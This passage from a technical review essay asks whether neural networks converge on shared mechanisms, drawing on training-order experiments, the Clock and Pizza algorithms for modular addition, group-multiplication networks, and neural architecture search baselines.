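*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) isolates the effect of the path much better than the skull comparison, although in a small network and on an easy task. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of image classifiers on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then on 5 to 9 for another ten, while the other took the groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence, so the two differed only in which group they saw first.

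Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 steps of shared training. Representational difference was defined as one minus the average centred kernel alignment at two layers, so identical representations would score zero. A further experiment replaced the two groups of digits with upright digits and the same digits rotated by 90 degrees, so that both stages used the same ten labels.

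| Order reversed | When measured | Pairs | Difference in representation | Predictions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | At matched accuracy | 16 | 0.139 | 3.06% |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | After 50,000 shared steps | 5 | 0.190 | 2.93% |
| Upright and rotated digits | At matched accuracy | 5 | 0.162 | 3.17% |

The difference showed no sign of shrinking during 50,000 steps of identical training. In the five pairs trained this long, it averaged 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, but five pairs are too few to establish that it grows.

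This persistence may occur because a relu unit gets no training signal from inputs on which it is inactive, so a unit that early training switches off may stay off. Mutlu compared relu with a leaky version that always lets a small signal through. After 50,000 steps, the average difference was 0.155 with relu and 0.115 with the leaky version, which had the smaller difference in all five pairs. This suggests that the type of unit affects how long a network's history influences it, but the sample is again small.

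How much the mechanisms differed is less clear. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of predictions, so some internal difference was likely. In the main experiment, new classifiers trained on the two networks' frozen representations, with 500 labelled examples per digit, performed within 0.09 percentage points of each other on average, so both representations contained nearly the same usable information about the digits. Differences in the scale of units could also explain some of the gap in centred kernel alignment.

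The main comparisons also lack a baseline pair that differs only in something trivial, such as the order of images within the first stage. The results therefore show that early training has a lasting effect, but not that the order of the digit groups matters more than any other early change.

### Many solutions in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks provide evidence from many runs on the same task, because neuroscientists who use them as models of brain circuits need to know whether one trained network is typical. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, even though they gave the same outputs during training. When the researchers reduced each network's activity to a simpler description of how it changes over time, the solutions fell into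 a handful of classes. The starting point therefore affected which of these recurring types a network learned.

Some parts of a solution can recur while others vary. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task and error measure developed several internal structures, but in most runs the group of units that produced one slow rhythm remained relatively independent of the other groups. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which networks stored a memory in either the timing or the rate of their activity, depending on their starting weights and training settings.

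Even when networks trained from different random seeds reach the same solution, the task may allow others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests this by training networks one after another. The researchers penalize each new network if a linear formula can predict its activity from an earlier network's activity, which pushes the search away from every solution found so far.

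Networks trained in the usual way tend to store information in activity patterns that stay still or drift slowly. The alternative networks solved the same tasks by storing it in patterns that changed continually, and some did better under difficult conditions outside their training. The usual solution was therefore not the only good one, and agreement between ordinary runs partly reflected the biases of the training method. This is strong evidence that the path of the search matters on these tasks, but they are simple laboratory tasks and may not have the demands that would rule out the alternatives.

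Degeneracy also depends on the task. The recurrent-network experiment that Yamins and Nayebi cite suggests that harder tasks narrow the range of dynamics that networks learn, though many different sets of weights can still implement those dynamics.

### What the view predicts

If the path decides the mechanism, changing the path should change the mechanism even when the architecture, the final data and the measure of error stay the same. Researchers could test this directly by using gradient descent to train a network on the skull's ancestors, one after another, and then on the skull itself. The network should then learn symmetry early and keep it. Training a second network on the same ancestors in random order would show whether any difference came from the order or just from the extra pictures.

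The view also predicts that agreement between two systems depends on how similar their searches were. Two networks trained by gradient descent from different seeds should have more in common with each other than with an evolved system that performs equally well. Agreement among today's networks would then be weak evidence about systems that learn by another method. Harder tasks and better performance should reduce the differences between systems only if they also eliminate alternative solutions or make the searches more alike.

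Researchers can best test these predictions on tasks where they can trace the algorithm a network learns. One such task is clock arithmetic, for which small networks have learned two different methods, known as the Clock and the Pizza.

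## Modular addition and the view that networks share an abstract algorithm

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number, called the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers have disagreed about whether the small networks that learn this task all use the same mechanism. Their dispute is the best-studied test of the view that separate networks share an abstract algorithm.

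### The Clock

Suppose the numbers 0 to 11 sit evenly around a circle, with the number a at an angle of 30a degrees. Adding two numbers is then the same as adding their angles, and a sum that passes 360 degrees wraps around automatically. A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, (cos x, sin x), so to add angles it needs the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

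For 4 + 1, the two angles are 120° and 30°, and the coordinates are (−0.50, 0.87) and (0.87, 0.50). The identities give (−0.87, 0.50), which is the point at 150°, the angle for 5.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and the highest score wins. The score measures how closely the computed point lines up with c's own point on the circle:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p.

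Here p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go around the circle as they run from 0 to p. With p = 12 and k = 1, the correct answer, 5, scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, and 11, on the opposite side, scores −1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer that they trained to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs, and after about 10,000 training steps it could also solve the rest. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle with k = 1 would leave almost no margin for error, since an answer off by one would score 0.998 and the correct answer 1. Several frequencies separate the answers much better, because their waves all peak together only at the correct one. With equal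 weights, the five waves would give the correct answer a score of 5 and the answer one above it a score of about −2.

Nanda and colleagues also tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse, and removing everything else improved it. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency, the error rose by only 3%. Clock logits at the five frequencies together explained 95% of the variance in the network's output.

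### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this because it uses one input to set the weight on another, but ReLU units are less suited to multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight and so adds the two embeddings (the vectors that stand for the two numbers). The network still placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly, but by a different method, which they called the Pizza.

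The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. For 4 and 1, the midpoint is (0.18, 0.68), which is 0.71 from the centre at an angle of 75°, half the answer's angle of 150°. For 10 and 7, which also add up to 5, the midpoint is at 255°, directly across the centre from the first one. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 5 lie on this line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

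To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, since 75° and 255° both double to 150° on the circle. It can do this approximately without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of relu units can compute an absolute value. The result is

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.71 for 4 + 1. The second is the Clock logit. The answer 5 therefore scores 0.71, its neighbours score 0.61, and 11 scores −0.71. The ranking matches the Clock's, but the margins are smaller.

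The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. For 7 + 1, the midpoint is the centre, the first factor is cos 90° = 0, and every answer scores 0. The numbers 8 and 2 have the same midpoint, so the midpoint does not determine whether the answer is 8 or 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but numbers that are nearly opposite still have a midpoint very close to the centre, so the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the others.

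Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of problems correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%.

### Evidence for two mechanisms

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare this network with one that had ordinary attention, both trained to add modulo 59. Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's responses to small changes in each number's embedding. The Pizza first adds the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. In the Clock, the response to a change in one number's embedding depends on the other number, so the responses should differ. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs whose numbers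 are equally far apart, as a share of its overall variation. It should be low for the Pizza, whose logits depend on the distance between a and b, and high for the Clock.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also isolated each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that each formula explains 81% of the variance of the other, so the Clock formula would explain most of the variance even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly.

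The choice between the two methods depended on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with varying blends of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned method switched from the Pizza to the Clock within a narrow range. In wider networks the switch required a larger share, perhaps because their ReLU layers could do more of the computation.

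Many networks did neither. Of the transformers that solved the task, only 34.31% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these methods for future work. However, their test for circles required the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to be almost pure waves, so a network could fail just because one of these directions mixed two circles.

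Circles can also be rare when a network's embeddings are very small. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, gave each number an embedding of just two coordinates and trained networks to add modulo 17. At each of four levels of weight decay, between 0 and 18 of 100 runs formed circles. The rest mostly formed perfect or imperfect grids. Networks with circles were more accurate on unseen sums, but still averaged only 60% to 77%. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across seven studies of modular addition, including those by Zhong and colleagues and by Muşat, which both found many networks without it.

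### The same dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over a harder task. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every combination can be undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

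Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn such groups through representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes group elements as matrices. The network looks up a matrix ρ(a) for each element a, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It then scores each answer c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in a plane and the score is exactly twice the Clock logit. The Clock would then be one case of a more general algorithm.

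S₅ has six basic sets of matrices, apart from a trivial one that maps every element to 1. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of the six explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with other seeds and settings differed in which sets they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results supported weak but not strong universality.

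Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on S₅ with the same architecture and found a different algorithm. For example, a network can check whether doing a and then b moves an object from place 1 to place 5. This happens if the place a moves the object to is also the place from which b moves an object to place 5. The network can compare these two places by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting the second place's value from the first's. The difference is zero only if the places match, and a pair of ReLU units gives its absolute value.

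Among the permutations of five objects, those that move the object in place 1 to place 5 form a coset. A coset is the set you get by combining every member of a subgroup with the same fixed element. Here, the subgroup is the permutations that leave one particular object where it is. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and you can identify any permutation by knowing, for each pair, whether it moves the object in the starting place to the finishing place.

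Stander and colleagues found that almost every hidden unit was nearly constant on each coset of some subgroup. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the networks' error fell, which the coset account predicts but the matrix account does not. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which records whether a permutation is even or odd. In their view, the logits resembled traces only because the networks were in effect counting the cosets that ab and c have in common.

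Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on S₅ and argued that both teams had seen part of the same structure. One of the basic sets of matrices acts on a four-dimensional space, where it shuffles five evenly spaced vectors just as the permutations shuffle five objects. Wu and colleagues found that each hidden unit's weights came from a pair of vectors in a set of vectors like this. Such weights draw on a single set of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

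This account also explains why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The common set needs only 5 vectors, and therefore 25 hidden units, while the rare set needs 10 vectors and 100 units.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. The program took about a third of the time needed to try all the inputs. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others, many of which departed from the proposed circuit when inspected. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. This doesn't refute the coset account, because turning an explanation into a proof can lose accuracy. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network in which the coset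 account could not be correct, and got results in the same direction as the original ones. The intervention results are therefore weak evidence for the coset account.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The Clock and the Pizza might also be partial descriptions of one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a candidate based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders after division by several smaller numbers can identify it if the smaller numbers have no common factors. Suppose c is between 0 and 90 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number in the range that meets both conditions is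 10, so c = 10.

Each list is a coset, and a wave can peak at exactly the numbers in it. Modulo 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 7. A wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so it does the same for remainders after division by 13. If both waves peak at the correct answer, c = 10, their sum is 2 there and lower everywhere else.

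This doesn't work as it stands for 59 or 113, which are prime and have no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets. Modulo 13, for example, a wave of frequency 5 that peaks at 0 has its next highest values at 8 and 5, which are 8 steps forwards and backwards from 0. Going another 8 steps in each direction leads to 3 and 10, where the wave is lower but still positive. In general, for a prime modulus n and frequency f, the step size d is the number for which fd leaves a remainder of 1 after division by n. An approximate coset is a run of numbers spaced d apart:

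{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}, with every number taken modulo n.

The wave has the same value at every number in an exact coset. In an approximate coset, its values are similar and decrease with the number of steps from the peak.

The proposed algorithm uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, a group of units responds when the answer is in a particular approximate coset, and the output layer adds up these responses. Both the Clock and the Pizza fit this description, but they compute the responses differently.

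A few frequencies are enough because every wave peaks at the correct answer, while at any wrong answer some waves are high and others low. Each additional random frequency makes it less likely, by a roughly constant factor, that a given wrong answer scores nearly as well as the correct one. The number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n, so the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues prove that the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if the number of random frequencies m satisfies

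m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and a modulus a hundred times larger needs only nine.

This proves that a small number of frequencies can work, but not that training will find such a solution. McCracken and colleagues therefore trained networks with many different moduli. In multilayer perceptrons and in both constant-attention and ordinary transformers, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus increased.

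### Discs and tori

A follow-up study compares the shapes that the numbers form inside these networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that a typical first-layer unit, before relu, computes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the unit most. If they are equal, the formula can be rewritten as

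cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Both brackets are coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. A group of such units carries no other information about a and b, and its activity across all pairs fills a flat disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the group encodes the two angles separately, and its activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In this model, first-layer units cannot form the circle of summed angles that the Clock requires, because that would involve multiplication.

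Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one frequency in each of the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the first-layer units, and the activity formed a disc. They also trained two kinds of multilayer perceptron. One added the embeddings of a and b and formed the same disc. The other joined them end to end and formed a torus. A topological analysis, which counts the holes in a shape, gave mostly the same result across 100 seeds for each design.

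They then compared the four designs using 703 trained networks. The main text gives 703 as the total, but the appendix gives it as the number for each design. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The table below gives this distance for the input pair that most activates each unit and for the two measures from the original Clock and Pizza study. Values can be compared only within a column.

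| Designs compared | Most exciting input pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding perceptron and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding perceptron and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenating perceptron and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Concatenating perceptron and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
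| Adding and concatenating perceptrons | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two transformers are the closest pair in every column, which supports the claim that they are similar. But they are not the same, since even the smallest distance in the table is statistically significant and gradient symmetricity clearly separates them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that this measure mainly shows how far the phases differ, and that some networks of the two types overlap on it. Their appendix also concludes that both transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that both first layers contain the disc produced by adding vectors.

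Zhong and colleagues found that the published Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers, even when it had only one circle to work with. If its first layer held only the disc, it should have failed on nearly opposite numbers, as the Pizza does. The information the disc lacks may be in the remaining 1% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer units in ordinary transformers contain a multiplied term of the kind the Clock needs. Deleting everything outside the disc and testing the network on nearly opposite numbers would show whether it relies on that remaining variance.

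*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract by the same group, takes a more moderate position, describing both transformers as having Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and the logits. This description fits the evidence better than calling the two networks identical, because they seem to begin in much the same way but to differ in how much they multiply and where.

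### Could so broad an abstraction fail?

A loose enough description of an abstract algorithm can fit any network. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem. The networks often learned only one frequency that gave exact cosets, along with others that did not, and the units for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The researchers then broadened their hypothesis to include approximate cosets. This was reasonable given the evidence, but it means those networks cannot also count as an independent test of the broader hypothesis.

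Parts of the broader version are hard to falsify. Any single wave is positive on a run of evenly spaced numbers, so a unit that follows a wave must respond to an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues add that units in later layers respond to combinations of approximate cosets. But every pattern on the numbers 0 to n − 1 is a sum of waves, so this claim rules something out only if the number of frequencies is small.

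The riskier predictions are about the waves themselves and how many there are. McCracken and colleagues replaced the units in multilayer perceptrons with fitted waves and kept 100% accuracy across a wide range of training settings, even though a first-layer unit could easily have mixed many frequencies or followed no regular pattern. In transformers, the simple waves fit the first layer well, but later layers also needed multiplied terms.

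The logarithmic growth does not hold for a perceptron with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings. That network learns about n/2 frequencies for a modulus of n, or 29 when n is 59. Adding a second hidden layer or learned embeddings reduces this to a few. McCracken and colleagues limit their prediction to networks with one of these additions, and say they do not know why the change occurs.

Multiplication modulo a prime provides a test on a different task, though it can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies about equally, which suggested a method quite different from the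 one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reorders the numbers by their exponents and finds that the network uses only a few frequencies, in a Clock. This is the same abstract algorithm as for addition, and the earlier analysis missed it because it looked for waves without reordering the numbers.

Similar solutions also appear when the training method changes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to add numbers shown as pictures, and the model also learned periodic features that combined through trigonometric identities. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks to add modulo 31 with several learning rules. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, so the logits were Clock-like. However, all these systems are neural networks learning closely related tasks. Periodic number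 codes in large language models are a separate question.

McCracken and colleagues' boldest prediction is that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. They base it on their own work on modular addition and on Stander and colleagues' permutation networks, and have not tested the groups in between. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the prediction could be correct without explaining much. All of their networks had units that were constant on cosets, but the coset account alone could not guarantee the accuracy of any of them.

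Networks with lines, curves or grids in place of circles may be the best place to look for a counterexample. If they solve the task without using a few clear frequencies, the proposed algorithm is not universal even for modular addition. If they contain such frequencies in an unfamiliar arrangement, the claim that the algorithm is universal for this task will have passed a difficult test.

### What still differs between networks

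Networks that fit the common description can still differ in which frequencies they use, how many they use, and whether their first layer forms a disc or a torus.

When the modulus is prime, the task gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. Doubling every number preserves addition, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but changes the frequency of every wave. The same is true of multiplying by any other number that is not a multiple of the modulus. Networks trained from different seeds may therefore learn different frequencies, and a researcher who knows the general algorithm still has to find the frequencies in each new network.

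The task also does not determine the phases or even the shape of the waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU units with independent random phases can solve modular addition as the hidden layer grows wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that square waves work as well as cosines in the same limit.

A linear map can turn the torus into the disc by adding the points for the two inputs together, but no map can recover the torus from the disc, because different pairs, such as (7, 1) and (8, 2), land on the same point at the disc's centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean learning either one common shape or a linear projection of it. By the stricter standard of strong universality, the disc and the torus are different representations. In the multilayer perceptrons, the difference comes from whether the designers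 chose, before training, to have the network add the two embeddings or receive them side by side.

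## Architecture search and the view that the search space decides what is found

Whether a perceptron formed a disc or a torus depended on its design. The search-space view is that convergence in general also depends on design, and that separate searches agree because their designers gave them the same parts and the same test. Neural architecture search is a good place to check this because the designers list the parts explicitly and researchers can work out what else a search could have found.

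### How a cell is built and scored

Most of the evidence comes from the DARTS search space, named after the method Differentiable Architecture Search. Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) estimate in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* that almost 80% of the new search methods at three leading conferences in the previous year reported major results in this space or a closely related one.

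A cell in this space is a small graph. Its two input nodes hold the outputs of the two preceding cells, and each of its four intermediate nodes receives data from exactly two earlier nodes. Every connection applies one of seven operations. Four are separable convolutions, which slide a small filter over each channel of the image and then mix the channels. They come in two sizes, each with a standard version and one whose filter is spread out to cover a larger area. Two are pooling operations, which take the maximum or the average of a small patch, and the seventh is a skip connection, which copies its input unchanged. Each intermediate node adds its two incoming results, and the output node joins the four intermediate results.

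The k-th intermediate node can choose its two sources in k(k + 1)/2 ways and its two operations in 7² ways. The number of possible cells is therefore

49 × 147 × 294 × 490 ≈ 10⁹.

The search designs one cell for most of the network and another for the two places where the image shrinks, so there are about 10¹⁸ possible architectures.

There are too many candidates to train each one fully, so searches use shortcuts. Some train each candidate only briefly, while others have all candidates share one set of weights. DARTS puts a weighted mixture of all the operations on every connection, adjusts the mixing weights by gradient descent, and keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights. Researchers then stack copies of the winning cell, often 20, and train the whole network from scratch.

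### What the winning cells have in common

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the winning cells from five well-known searches, including DARTS, NASNet and the evolved AmoebaNet. The cells tended to be wide, with most intermediate nodes connected directly to the inputs, and shallow, with few steps on the longest path to the output. The DARTS cell scores 3.5 for width, where the widest possible cell scores 4, and its longest path has three steps, where the minimum is two.

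To find out why, Shu and colleagues randomly rewired the winning cells and trained the resulting networks. The wider and shallower a cell was, the faster and more steadily it learned. Randomly changing the operations while keeping the wiring had almost no effect on learning speed.

They also offer a mathematical explanation for simplified cells without relu or similar functions. In the widest cell, node i multiplies the input x by a single matrix, Wᵢx. In the narrowest, the nodes form a chain, so node i computes Wᵢ⋯W₁x. If Lᵢ limits how sharply the gradient for Wᵢ can change in the wide cell, the limit in the narrow cell is

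Lᵢ × λ₁ × … × λᵢ₋₁,

where λⱼ is the largest eigenvalue of Wⱼ, a measure of how much that matrix can stretch its input. If every λ is 1.5, the limit for the fourth matrix is about 3.4 times higher. Sharper changes in the gradient make training slower and less stable.

Searches typically score candidates before training has finished, so they favour networks that learn quickly, which are not always the best once fully trained. When Shu and colleagues made all five winning cells as wide and shallow as possible, error fell for all five on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), but rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet. The shared preference for wide, shallow cells therefore seems to come from the shared scoring method, as the search-space view predicts. Defenders of the path view could also claim this result, since the cells won because gradient descent trains them quickly.

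Wan and colleagues looked for common parts in a much larger collection of more than 50,000 architectures, produced by random sampling and over ten search methods. They measured an operation's importance by replacing or rewiring it and averaging the predicted change in accuracy. Among the top 5% of architectures, the two ordinary separable convolutions and the skip connection were the only ones of the seven types of operation that mattered in the main cell. To check the predictions, they trained 30 architectures from scratch with some operations switched off. On average, they could disable five of an architecture's 16 operations, starting with the least important, before accuracy fell significantly.

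Skip connections helped only when they formed a residual link, which adds a block's input to its output. Residual links are the central idea of ResNet, a hand-designed network from 2015. They appeared in 98.5% of the top architectures, but about half of all randomly sampled architectures would also have one. The search space therefore explains a good part of the agreement, but the rise from half to nearly all must come from the task, the training method or the scoring.

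Wan and colleagues then sampled architectures at random under two rules: include a residual link, and otherwise use only the two ordinary separable convolutions. Two of these architectures, enlarged and fully trained, had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine published winners, retrained in the same way, ranged from 2.27% to 2.92%. The two rules described the important features that the winners shared, and both were already familiar from hand-designed networks.

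### Random baselines

If the search space mostly determines what a search finds, a crude search should do nearly as well as a sophisticated search of the same space. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested this on images and text. Their method sampled thousands of architectures at random, ranked them using shared weights, and fully trained the best. For text they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

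Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, went further and dropped the usual cell. In their best version, 32 nodes start in a ring, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, and a random process then rewires most of the links. Every node applies the same type of convolution. They reported the average result of five networks, without selecting the best ones.

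| Test | Searched architecture | Random alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Text, perplexity (lower is better) | DARTS: 55.7 | Random search: 55.5, and 56.5 in a second run |
| CIFAR-10, error | DARTS: 2.76% | Random search: 2.85%, averaging 2.92% over six runs |
| ImageNet, accuracy | NASNet-A: 74.0%; AmoebaNet-C: 75.7% | Random wiring: 74.7% |

Li and Talwalkar had to tune random search's settings to get results this good. An earlier random baseline that tried only eight architectures on the text task reached a worse perplexity of 59.4.

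Much of the reported progress in architecture search came from better training. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random samples from each method's own search space on five image datasets. By their figures, the searched architectures were worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, searching improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points, while changes to training, such as training for longer and using altered copies of the images, improved it by more than three. They also fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space, and all were between 96.18% and 97.56% accurate.

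Yang and colleagues also replaced the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, and accuracy shifted by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure of the cell matters more than the operations. But the poor list still contained convolutions and skip connections, so it kept simple versions of the parts that Wan and colleagues later found important.

These baselines show that the choice of search method matters little for accuracy. But networks with equal scores can have very different wiring, so the searches may not have found the same mechanism. If anything, the baselines weaken the view that the task determines the mechanism, because the image tasks allow many wirings. If searches agree on one wiring, something other than the task must explain it. Design choices still matter when the wiring is random. Xie and colleagues found that networks from one random process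 usually differed by only a few tenths of a point in accuracy, while the averages of different processes differed by up to three points. They stress that their networks still reflect human assumptions, since people chose the random process.

### A search over lower-level operations

A fairer test is to give the search simpler parts and see whether it rebuilds familiar ones. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) did this for language models, using an evolutionary search that edited programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Self-attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. The search tried about 25,000 programs and scored each by how well it predicted text after a fixed amount of computing.

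Two changes produced most of the improvement. One was a small convolution inside attention, which mixes each position's values with those just before it. The other was to square the output of relu. Squared relu was uncommon, but So and colleagues point out that it is closely related to a gated unit that people had already designed. A gated unit multiplies two signals so that one controls how much of the other gets through. This one computes

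y = Ux · max(Vx, 0).

If the matrices U and V are equal, y is the square of relu(Ux), which is 9 when Ux = 3 and 0 when Ux = −2. Evolutionary search and human designers therefore arrived at nearly the same function. Because the search had no ready-made gated unit to select, this is better evidence of convergence than a residual link in a DARTS cell.

The rest of the architecture is much weaker evidence. In this search space, 78% of random programs as long as a transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Because of this, So and colleagues filled the starting population with copies of the transformer, and the winner inherited its self-attention from them. It also contained leftover operations that neither helped nor hurt, such as multiplying some values by −1.12. AutoML-Zero avoids the problem of inheritance because it started from empty programs, but it was run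 on far smaller tasks.

### Searches run by language models

Language models can propose architectures as ordinary code, so the search is not limited to a fixed list of parts. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system of language models ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The search produced 105 architectures that outperformed existing designs in the researchers' tests. These relied mainly on gating and convolutions, and rarely on more exotic ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

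This looks like another rediscovery of the parts in Primer, but the search setup favored that result. The starting design, DeltaNet, already contained short convolutions. The system also had access to a library distilled from about 100 papers, and a language model classified 51.7% of all design ideas as coming from that library and only 10.1% as original. A third of each candidate's score came from a language-model judge, whose scale gave DeltaNet 5 points and a gated version of it the maximum of 10. The scoring therefore rewarded gating, which was also in the library.

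There is some evidence that the favoured parts are useful in their own right. Xu and colleagues turned the patterns in the 105 winners into design rules and applied them to three other model families. The selected variants improved by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points on average. The largest gain was in the family most similar to DeltaNet.

*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) similarly reports that design principles learned in one line of evolving image networks transferred to others. Useful principles would transfer in this way, so the result doesn't show that separate searches would discover the same ones.

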